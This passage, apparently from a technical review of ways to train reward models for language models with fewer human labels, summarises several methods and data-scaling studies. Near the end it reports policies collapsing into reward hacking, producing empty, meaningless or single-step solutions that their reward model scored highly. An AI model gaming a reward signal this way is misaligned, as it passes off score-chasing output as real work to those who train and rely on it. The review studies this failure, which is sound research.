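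On the Chatbot Arena votes, the largest model reached 64.8% with the 7,000 human-labelled comparisons and 65.1% with the 100,000 AI-labelled ones. Adding the forum stage to the 7,000 human-labelled comparisons raised the result from 64.8% to 66.7%, a larger gain than switching to the AI labels gave. Training on the 800,000 comparisons without forum votes did better still, at 68.1%.

The forum stage also improved the policies trained with the reward models. The researchers trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on their own preference data, but put only one through the forum stage first. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The forum stage raised the policy's scores on five internal benchmarks, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for open-ended questions to 7.9 for code. The gains were smaller on three public benchmarks. The internal benchmarks follow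 the Arena-Hard method, which uses an AI judge, so these results don't show whether people would prefer the new policy.

The experiments compare training with and without the whole forum stage, which contains nearly 20 times as many human preferences as the largest fine-tuning collection. They therefore do not isolate the effect of unlabelled data, but they show that human votes cast for another purpose can partly replace comparisons that a developer would have to pay for.

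### Predicting two responses without a verdict

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, designed an extra stage that needs no verdicts at all. Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and outputs a letter, A or B, for the better one. Before it learns to do this, they train it to write both responses itself, given only the prompt. If A and B are the two responses, the loss is

loss = −log P(A given the prompt) − log P(B given the prompt and A)

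The first stage is next-token prediction on text that contains two responses in a row, so it is strictly self-supervised. The researchers used 400,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection and ignored the labels. In the second stage, they trained on labelled comparisons with label smoothing, which sets the target at 90% for the labeller's choice and 10% for the other response, to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

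On RewardBench, a standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 74.1%. Switching to a model that outputs a letter raised the score to 80.0%, adding label smoothing raised it to 80.7%, and the full method reached 85.1%. More than half of the paper's 11-point headline gain therefore comes from the switch to letter output. In a direct test, removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points.

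Removing only the second term of the loss lowered the score by 1.9 points. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on single responses, so about half of the benefit seems to come from training on more responses and half from training on them in pairs.

Next-token training helped here, which is surprising because on its own it had almost no effect in Askell and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that they trained their network on Reddit comments, whereas this one was trained on responses much closer to those it would later score. A test on summaries suggests that this difference matters. The researchers trained models on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons of summaries.

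| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General responses, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Even unrelated responses helped, but related ones helped considerably more. A developer with few labels for a new task might therefore benefit from first generating many responses to that task.

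The paper also reports that a model trained on 3,000 human-labelled summary comparisons reached 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. The first model had already been through both stages of general training, one of which used labelled data, so the experiment shows a large saving in labels for the new task but not in labels overall.

The first stage also helped when the researchers trained policies with PPO. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4, was 4.6% before PPO. It rose to 8.8% with label smoothing but no first stage, and to 12.6% with the full method.

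Wang, Gan and colleagues report that a version trained without the labelled stage performed comparably well. This is weak evidence that unlabelled responses can teach preferences by themselves, because the model started from an instruction-tuned Llama that its developers had already trained on preferences.

### Telling one model's responses from another's

A different way to get training pairs without human judgement is to record which model wrote each response. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built a method called POLAR on this idea. They take two responses to a prompt from one language model, A₁ and A₂, and a third, B, from another. The reward model reads two responses at a time and learns to give the pair from the same model a higher score:

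loss = log(1 + exp(r(A₁, B) − r(A₁, A₂)))

This stage also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the label records who wrote a response, not how good it is. Nobody has to judge the responses, so the stage is self-supervised in a broad sense, although the network doesn't predict missing text as it does in ordinary pretraining.

POLAR's reward model judges a response by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt. It needs the reference because being able to tell two models apart doesn't show which one is better. In the fine-tuning stage, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second higher than the third. During reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a good reference for each prompt, and the policy gets a higher reward for responses that resemble it in the ways that matter to people.

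In the paper's most striking result, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model scored 81.0% on predicting preferences in science and technology questions, while the best existing reward model scored 54.8%. The extra pretraining probably explains little of this lead, because the researchers' reward models still predicted preferences competitively when they were only fine-tuned. POLAR also had the top-ranked response as a reference in this test. The researchers also gave it to the rival models, but those models had not learned to use a reference.

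The pretraining mattered more for policy quality. The researchers used different reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. Before this training, the policy averaged 56.5.

| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, no reference response | 57.6 | 59.7 |
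| Fine-tuned only, with a reference response | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR pretraining, fine-tuning and a reference response | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The pretraining added about 3 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger, and the reference response added about 2 points and 1 point respectively. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate the references directly, its average did not improve from 56.4.

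A reward model built on WorldPM, with 72 billion parameters and no reference responses, brought the same policy to 60.5. Dou and colleagues present this as a win for their reward model, which is a tenth of the size. But their 7-billion-parameter model brought it to 60.8 with a reference response and no extra pretraining, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether forum votes or model identities make better training data.

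They also found that the pretraining loss falls predictably with size. In models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, it was proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. This loss measures how well a reward model tells other models apart, and lowering it may not improve predictions of human preferences. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter POLAR models predicted preferences about equally well, even though policies trained with the larger one were better.

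### Training on the model's own confident labels

In self-training, the developer trains a reward model on a small labelled set, has it label a much larger unlabelled one, and trains it again on both. Galatolo and Beloucif similarly used a probe to label 50,000 pairs, but they trained policies on those pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, instead used the new labels to improve the reward model that had produced them.

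If a model trains on all its own labels, it learns only to repeat what it already predicts. He et al. therefore keep a label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8. After each round of training, the model labels the unlabelled pairs again, and more of them usually pass the threshold.

They tested this on about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, which mix human and AI labels, and hid most of the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

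| Base model | Labels used at the start | After the labelled set | After three rounds of self-training | With all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

With Llama, self-training closed almost nine-tenths of the gap in score between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. After learning from the first 43,750 labels, the model could therefore get most of the gain in this score that the remaining 650,000 or so labels provided from the responses alone. Some of the improvement may come from more training steps, since each round continues training the previous model on a larger set.

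In self-training, the model's labels derive from the human and AI labels it started with, so the method is not self-supervised. It applies the preferences in those labels to more responses, and it can spread mistakes too. A confidence threshold removes low-confidence labels, but not wrong labels that the model gives with high confidence.

Self-training can fail to help, or even do harm, on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, which tends to favour simpler responses. Gemma chose the right response in 36% of these pairs after training on the labelled set, well below chance, and three rounds of self-training did not change that. The researchers also self-trained PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, without any new labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its accuracy on safety questions more than doubled, but its accuracy on Chat Hard fell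 from 53.3% to 43.0%. They attribute the problem to a preference for longer responses, which helps in the ordinary chat category and hurts in Chat Hard. The larger Llama model improved in both categories.

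## Reward models trained without human preference labels

Forum votes and self-training reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy, but both still rely on human judgments. A more direct way to measure what human preference labels contribute is to train two reward models from the same starting network, one with the labels and one without, and compare them. Any quality the second model has comes from something other than those labels.

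The methods below test the effect of removing human preference labels. They get their training signal from a network's own predictions or from deliberately damaged text. Verdicts from a prompted AI judge would make a poor test, because the judge's developers probably trained it on human preferences. These methods still depend on people in other ways, which affects how much the test can show.

### Finding labels that predict one another

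Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a purely pretrained model label the comparisons itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. On the Alpaca comparisons, where people chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, a pretrained Llama model asked about each comparison separately scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

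Each item is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label is True or False. To score a set of labels, ICM shows the model all the labelled claims except one and records the probability it gives to the missing label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P = Σ log p(label of a claim, given the claim and all the other labelled claims)

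This sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. But "everything is True" is also a rule, and a very predictable one. ICM therefore adds a consistency constraint: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be True. If I is the number of contradictions, the full score is

U = α × P − I

where α is a weight that normally starts at 50.

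Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that correct code is more harmless than code that cheats its tests, and the reverse of each. The constraint leaves four ways to label them. Two of these favour either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so the labels in one pair don't help to predict those in the other. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. These are equally consistent, since one is the other with every label flipped. The choice between them depends on the model's understanding of "harmless", which it acquired in pretraining.

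Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label causes a contradiction, it tries each consistent way of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
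4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T drops as the search goes on.

With the paper's settings, ICM accepts a 5-point drop in its score 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. It can therefore escape a poor set of labels early on. In one test, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

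The repair in step 3 matters because the score includes only a small penalty for contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. With α at 50, a 4% rise in the probability of a single label offsets that penalty.

### Results with Llama and Claude

After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. They did this with Llama 3.1 70B on about 2,000 Alpaca comparisons and tested it on 933 others, using the majority verdict of four people as the correct answer.

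| Source of the training labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| People, one verdict per comparison | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| ICM, no human labels | 68.0% |

The model was slightly more accurate on this test without the human labels. But Alpaca's training set has only one human verdict per comparison, which is probably noisier than the four-person majority in the test set, so the experiment can't show whether ICM would also beat more careful human labels.

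Both parts of the score contribute to the result. Without the consistency constraint, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with every example given the same label. An older method, which relies mainly on consistency, fits a linear probe that gives a claim's two possible answers opposite scores. It reached only 53.0%.

The researchers then tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using a variant for large datasets. The variant splits the comparisons into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group, relabels that group and repeats. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way averaged 79% on RewardBench. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6% but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained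 on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained two assistants with reinforcement learning, one using the ICM reward model and the other using a reward model trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. On average, the two scored about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were higher quality. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

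Removing the human labels made the reward model somewhat less accurate but didn't lower the average quality of the policy. Another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, compared the assistants, with no human judges. Since reward models inherit values from their base models, a judge built on Claude might favour an assistant trained on Claude's idea of a good answer.

### Preferences the base model would not guess

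ICM can only find a preference that is salient to the base model, meaning one the model readily associates with the task description. To demonstrate this, the researchers made pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. Personal tastes and a company's house style could pose the same problem.

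Widely shared moral judgements seem to be salient enough for ICM to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four pretrained models. On 2,024 everyday moral claims, its labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. Results on a second benchmark varied more. For Mistral 7B, agreement rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian questions. These questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, so they are the closest in form to the comparisons used for reward models. Models fine-tuned on human labels agreed with people more often than ICM's labels did on this benchmark, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

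Unsupervised methods can also fail by learning an obvious pattern in the data instead of the one the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own earlier labels. When the task was to sort political statements by factual correctness, most methods sorted them by political leaning. When the task was to find some other quality in news comments, they tended to find toxicity. The methods also got worse at choosing the correct solution to a mathematics problem when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

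These were classification tasks, but a reward model could fail in the same way, for example by learning to reward length or agreement with the user. The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples had the same correct answer. Comparisons largely avoid that problem, because showing each pair in both orders makes half the claims true. A problem that is harder to avoid is that no method reliably gave confident answers to mathematics problems and uncertain ones to political opinions when the researchers mixed the two. Preference data also contains pairs with no right answer, and a method without labels may be confident about those too.

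### Scoring captions above damaged copies

Reward models can also be trained without preference labels by deliberately creating the worse response in each pair. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They took captions people had written for web images and damaged them with simple text edits. Most edits change a colour, number, size or position, such as turning a red fence blue. Others shuffle the sentences, attach the end of a different caption or substitute another image's caption. The reward model learns to score the original above the damaged copy.

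The network, a Qwen3-VL model, stays frozen. The researchers average its activations at one layer over the words of the response and train only a linear head on that average, so the reward model is in effect a linear probe. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has 2,048 weights. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but compares each original caption with all eight damaged ones in its small batch.

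The paper gives a simple mathematical argument for making small edits. Suppose a caption has a topic and a detail that may be right or wrong, and that a fraction η of the original captions have the detail right. If the worse caption always comes from another image, accurate and inaccurate captions are equally common on both sides. The best possible score then depends only on whether the topic fits the image. If the worse caption is the same caption with the detail switched, the best score puts the correct version above the incorrect one by

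log(η / (1 − η))

When η is 0.8, this gap is 1.39. Edits can therefore teach accuracy even when some originals are wrong, as long as more than half are right. The experimental results are consistent with this. A model trained only on captions from other images separated its training pairs with 99% accuracy but scored slightly below the untrained network on a benchmark.

Using model-written captions as the worse examples in training also failed. A head trained to prefer people's captions to a model's scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and the captions it picked had more invented objects than randomly chosen ones. It had learned to tell whether a person or a model wrote a caption and, unlike POLAR, had no human rankings to correct this.

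Layer choice mattered more than any training setting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using the layer six before the last, instead of the last layer, raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five benchmark categories. The best layer was 4 to 12 before the last, depending on the model, which is consistent with Galatolo and Beloucif's results for text.

With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The two scored nearly the same on two other benchmarks. The head did best on factual errors. In Multimodal RewardBench's general categories, it beat GPT-4o on correctness (72.6% to 62.6%) but trailed it on preference (63.6% to 69.0%). On the general requests in VL-RewardBench, it scored 47.5%, slightly below chance. Training on damaged captions seems to teach the head to judge faithfulness to the image much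 better than it teaches it to judge what people like.

The researchers also compared the damaged captions with RLAIF-V, a curated set of AI-labelled pairs. With 15,000 pairs and a frozen 2-billion-parameter network, accuracy on the five categories was 57% to 58% with the damaged captions and 54% with the curated pairs. When the researchers trained the whole network on the curated pairs, accuracy rose to 61%. The labels were therefore more useful when training could change the network's features.

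### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two heads with similar scores on one benchmark still rewarded different things. Li and colleagues ranked the damaged captions by how much the edit lowered a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% on spotting invented details and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

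Response length also accounted for some of the benchmark's results. On the safety and bias questions, the 2-billion-parameter head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter head 18.7%, after the same kind of training. The smaller head tended to give higher scores to shorter responses, and the larger head to longer ones. The training doesn't determine whether shorter or longer responses score higher, because most of the edits leave the length unchanged.

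Benchmark accuracy also failed to predict which head would be better at best-of-16 selection. Heads trained on damaged captions chose captions with no fewer invented objects than the policy's single most likely caption. According to the paper, such a head measures how different a response looks from a damaged caption, which is a poor measure of how wrong the response is. The researchers then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, each with one correct and one wrong output according to automatic checks. This head reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 percentage points, while its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The same check labeled the captions and measured the improvement, so the result shows fewer invented objects but not better captions in general.

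### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Training one normally requires people to label which steps are correct, which is even more expensive than having them compare responses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) replaces these labels with a language model's own probabilities. Although the labels concern correctness rather than preference, removing them tests what human labels contribute in the same way.

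They put a plus sign after each step before a possible first error and a minus sign after the error itself, and ask how probable the model finds these signs. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the two signs after a given step, the score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p₋(j) + Σ log p₊(t), summed over the steps t before j

Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The score is −2.30 for a first error at step one, −0.46 at step two, −2.23 at step three, and −1.82 for no error (three plus signs). The second step is therefore the most plausible first error.

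The method scores about 13 solutions together, using the marks on earlier solutions as examples for later ones. As with ICM, labels that agree with one another can be predictable without being right. The score was sometimes highest when every solution was marked as having an error at its first step, or when none was marked as having an error. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into these two categories. They then trained a process reward model, built on the same network, to give the highest-scoring marks.

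ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error. On its easiest problems, the method scored an F1 of 58.3, compared with 49.8 when the same network judged each solution separately. On the hardest problems, it scored 39.8, compared with 26.6. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The paper acknowledges that the best reward models trained with labels may still find errors more accurately.

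When choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an otherwise identical model trained on human step labels averaged 60.0%. This is weak evidence about the value of labels, because all ten reward models in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of the problems.

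The differences were clearer in reinforcement learning. The table gives the policies' average accuracy on the three benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results. An asterisk marks a policy that later collapsed into reward hacking; its score comes from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

| Policy | Reward for a correct final answer | Process rewards, human step labels | Process rewards, no labels |
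|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to measure | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to measure | 48.6%* |

Policies trained with the reward model that learned from human labels ended up writing empty or meaningless responses, which that reward model scored highly. With the unsupervised reward model, only Qwen2.5-7B collapsed. It collapsed after about 100 training steps instead of 30, and less severely, writing one correct step and then stopping.

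To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used the ordinary supervised method to train another reward model on the unsupervised model's labels. The policy still exploited this reward model by writing the whole solution as a single step, but it no longer gave empty responses. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels, not the training method. The researchers don't know why the human labels make the reward model easier to exploit.

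### Where human judgement still enters

None of these methods needs a person to judge each training example, but people still influence the result in several places.

| | ICM | Damaged captions | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Purely pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
| What tells the model which answers are good | A written claim, such as "more helpful and harmless" | Captions by people and a choice of edits | A written prompt with rules for judging steps |
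| Labels used to choose settings | None reported | Benchmark labels, to choose the layer | Correct answers, to choose how to combine step scores |
| Main test of the reward model | Human verdicts | Benchmark labels | Errors marked by people |

The starting network is probably the most important of these. Developers usually train instruction-tuned models on human demonstrations and preferences, so a reward model built on one may benefit from labels that someone else collected. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that their network's developers had not trained it on labels for individual steps, but other human labels could still have helped. Malik and colleagues' text reward models also performed better when they started from instruction-tuned networks. Of the three, ICM is the best test of training without human preference labels because it starts from a network that has only been pretrained.

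Labels used to choose settings have less influence, but they can still affect the comparison. Li and colleagues chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench, and that choice made a difference of 5.8 points. They therefore treat this benchmark as part of development and rely on the other two for evidence that the method works on new data. Some unsupervised probes also leave open which end of their scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction fitted the correct labels better, which a developer without labels could not do.

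The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rewards can depend on references, rules or environments that people created, even when people don't need to evaluate each output. For example, the automatic checks on the policy's captions require information about which objects are in each image.

Training an assistant with ICM would still require human work. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest having people write the principles the assistant should follow and using ICM to label which response follows them better. People would then have to judge at least some of these labels to check that the model had interpreted the principles as intended.

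## How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Comparing reward models trained with and without human labels shows what the labels contribute in total, but a developer usually has to decide whether to buy more. A data-scaling curve helps with that decision by plotting a reward model's quality against the number of comparisons used to train it, with the base model and training method held fixed. The slope at any point is the marginal value of a label, or how much quality would rise if the developer bought one more.

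These curves often come close to a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that every doubling of the data takes up the same width. Accuracy then follows

accuracy = a + b × log₂(M)

where M is the number of comparisons, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling. One more label adds about 1.44 × b / M, so its value falls in proportion to the number of labels the developer already has. At 64,000 labels, another one is worth an eighth of what it was worth at 8,000.

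### Curves from human labels

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured an early curve of accuracy against the number of comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 points. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 9,000 comparisons would add about 0.19 points, and going from 64,000 to 65,000 would add about 0.02.

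Doubling the model was therefore worth about as much as tripling the comparisons, although not all of that gain need come from pretraining.

The line must eventually flatten because accuracy has a ceiling. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the comparisons was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. People often disagreed on this task. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

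Reports that accuracy has levelled off need checking against a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the accuracy of a 125-million-parameter model against human labels after training on different shares of a dataset. Average accuracy was 60.4% with a tenth of the data, 63.1% with a fifth and 65.6% with two-fifths. The paper describes the gains as tapering off beyond 30–40% of the data, but the two doublings added 2.7 and 2.5 points, close to the equal gains of a logarithmic curve. Accuracy then fell to 64.9% with half the data, where the same curve would give a rise of about 0.8 points, though a single drop this small could be chance.

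*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the accuracy of Meta's reward models did not plateau as they were trained on more human comparisons. Accuracy can keep rising even when each new comparison adds very little.

The accuracy gained from doubling the number of comparisons also depends on the dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets, three with mainly human labels and one, UltraFeedback, with AI labels. The average gain per doubling was highest on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, at 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the base model. On all four datasets, models with 7 billion parameters gained less per doubling than smaller ones. We would expect this if better pretrained models start closer to the accuracy ceiling.

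These gains were measured on unseen comparisons from the same collection. On RewardBench, which has other kinds of prompts, more data often did not help and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that pooling almost all the popular public collections did not match a curated mixture, and Wang and colleagues found that training on more forum votes had no clear benefit on subjective tests. The value of another label therefore depends on whether it comes from the kind of task the reward model will be used for.

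### The first few thousand comparisons

Measuring a whole curve with human labels is expensive, so some researchers instead use a gold model, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth. It labels the comparisons, and the researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict its labels. They can then check the proxies against the gold model as often as they like.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss barely better than chance. Larger proxies didn't pass this threshold with substantially fewer comparisons, although the researchers note that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

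They also checked whether the small datasets simply gave the proxies too few training steps. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold score of the chosen responses, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Beating chance does not always take 2,000 comparisons. Galatolo and Beloucif trained only linear probes on newer base models, and these predicted preferences better than chance after 500 labels. Whether a reward model appears to beat chance also depends on the measure. If it puts most pairs in the right order but gives the two responses nearly equal scores, its accuracy is above chance while its loss stays near the chance level.

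Above the threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the opposite with mostly human labels. One possible reason for the difference is that a gold model's labels are perfectly consistent, so inconsistency in the labels doesn't limit how accurate a large proxy can become.

### A formula for the value of more data

Gao and colleagues found neat formulas for how results depend on the size of the proxy, but not for how they depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. It concerns the quality of the chosen responses rather than accuracy. The gain is the amount by which a policy's average gold reward exceeds that of the policy it started from, and they prove that, in a simplified model,

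gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The terms are:

- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. If all responses were equally good, there would be nothing to gain from choosing between them.
- K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It stands for how far comparisons collected for some prompts help with others.

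The square root and the logarithm appear because the best of m random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The simplified model assumes that the comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

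The budget K limits the gain in a similar way. Picking the best of N responses produces a divergence of roughly log N, so a budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K responses. The formula takes the minimum of the two limits, so if K is the smaller, collecting more labels doesn't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by log 10, or about 2.3, which allows a choice among about ten times as many responses.

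Suppose p is 1% and K is large enough not to matter. With 30,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600 and the limit is 3.58σ. With 300,000, 2pM is 6,000 and the limit is 4.17σ. The tenfold increase in data raises the limit by 0.59σ, or 17%.

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large M and K, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The policy uses its M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. It then picks the highest-ranked response that is relevant to the prompt. The result still holds when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise, but it then requires more comparisons.

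### Testing the formula

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on Qwen3 networks that had only been pretrained, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, but did not use the votes cast there. For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter assistant wrote 600 responses, and the researchers grouped these into 300 pairs for the gold model to label. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the labelled pairs.

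To measure quality, they had each proxy pick the best of N responses to 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. They recorded the average gold reward at whichever N gave the highest value, and fitted the curve

peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes (R² = 0.992). A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%.

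The fitted curve also predicts that going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises accuracy by 0.34 × b, because √(log M) increases from 3.21 to 3.55. This gain is a third of the predicted rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Going from 600 to 6,000 accounts for 41% of that rise and takes only 5,400 extra labels instead of 270,000, so each of those early labels adds about 60 times as much accuracy on average. If the curve continued to 3 million comparisons, the extra 2.7 million would add a gain equal to 30% of the rise between 600 and 300,000.

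The evidence for logarithmic growth is much stronger than that for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation and was statistically indistinguishable from the square-root curve. With the same endpoints, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range. However, the tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free.

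In the noisy experiments, the researchers drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to it. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They tested the two smaller proxies this way, and the square-root curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. These percentages measure how well the curve's shape fits the results, so they don't show how much the noise lowered quality.

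The simplified model also differs considerably from the way these proxies work. The proxies scored new responses to new prompts, so they must have learned features that carry over, whereas the theory gives no information about unlabelled responses. The theory also assumes bell-shaped rewards, but the gold scores were skewed on all four prompts the researchers examined. The formula may therefore fit the curve well for reasons other than those in the proof.

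Larger datasets also meant more training, because each training step used 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that extra steps alone do little, but they used different models. A similar test here would help separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

Finally, the researchers chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer relying on human labels could only estimate. They got similar curves with exponential tilting, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by giving each sampled response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Neither best-of-N nor tilting trains a policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that PPO produced much smaller gains on reasoning tasks than best-of-N did with the same reward models. More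 comparisons could therefore improve a trained policy less than the formula suggests.

### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

A developer can enlarge a dataset by adding prompts or by collecting more pairs for the prompts it already has. Aouad and colleagues only added prompts, with 300 pairs for each. Their smallest dataset of 600 comparisons therefore covered just two prompts, and spreading 600 comparisons over 600 prompts would probably produce a better reward model. Their curve doesn't show how accuracy changes when the number of prompts is fixed and the number of pairs grows.

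Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question separately, using 11,000 mathematics questions and labels for whether each solution was correct. In one series, they kept all the questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Both series start with 55,000 training examples, so they can be compared at equal size.

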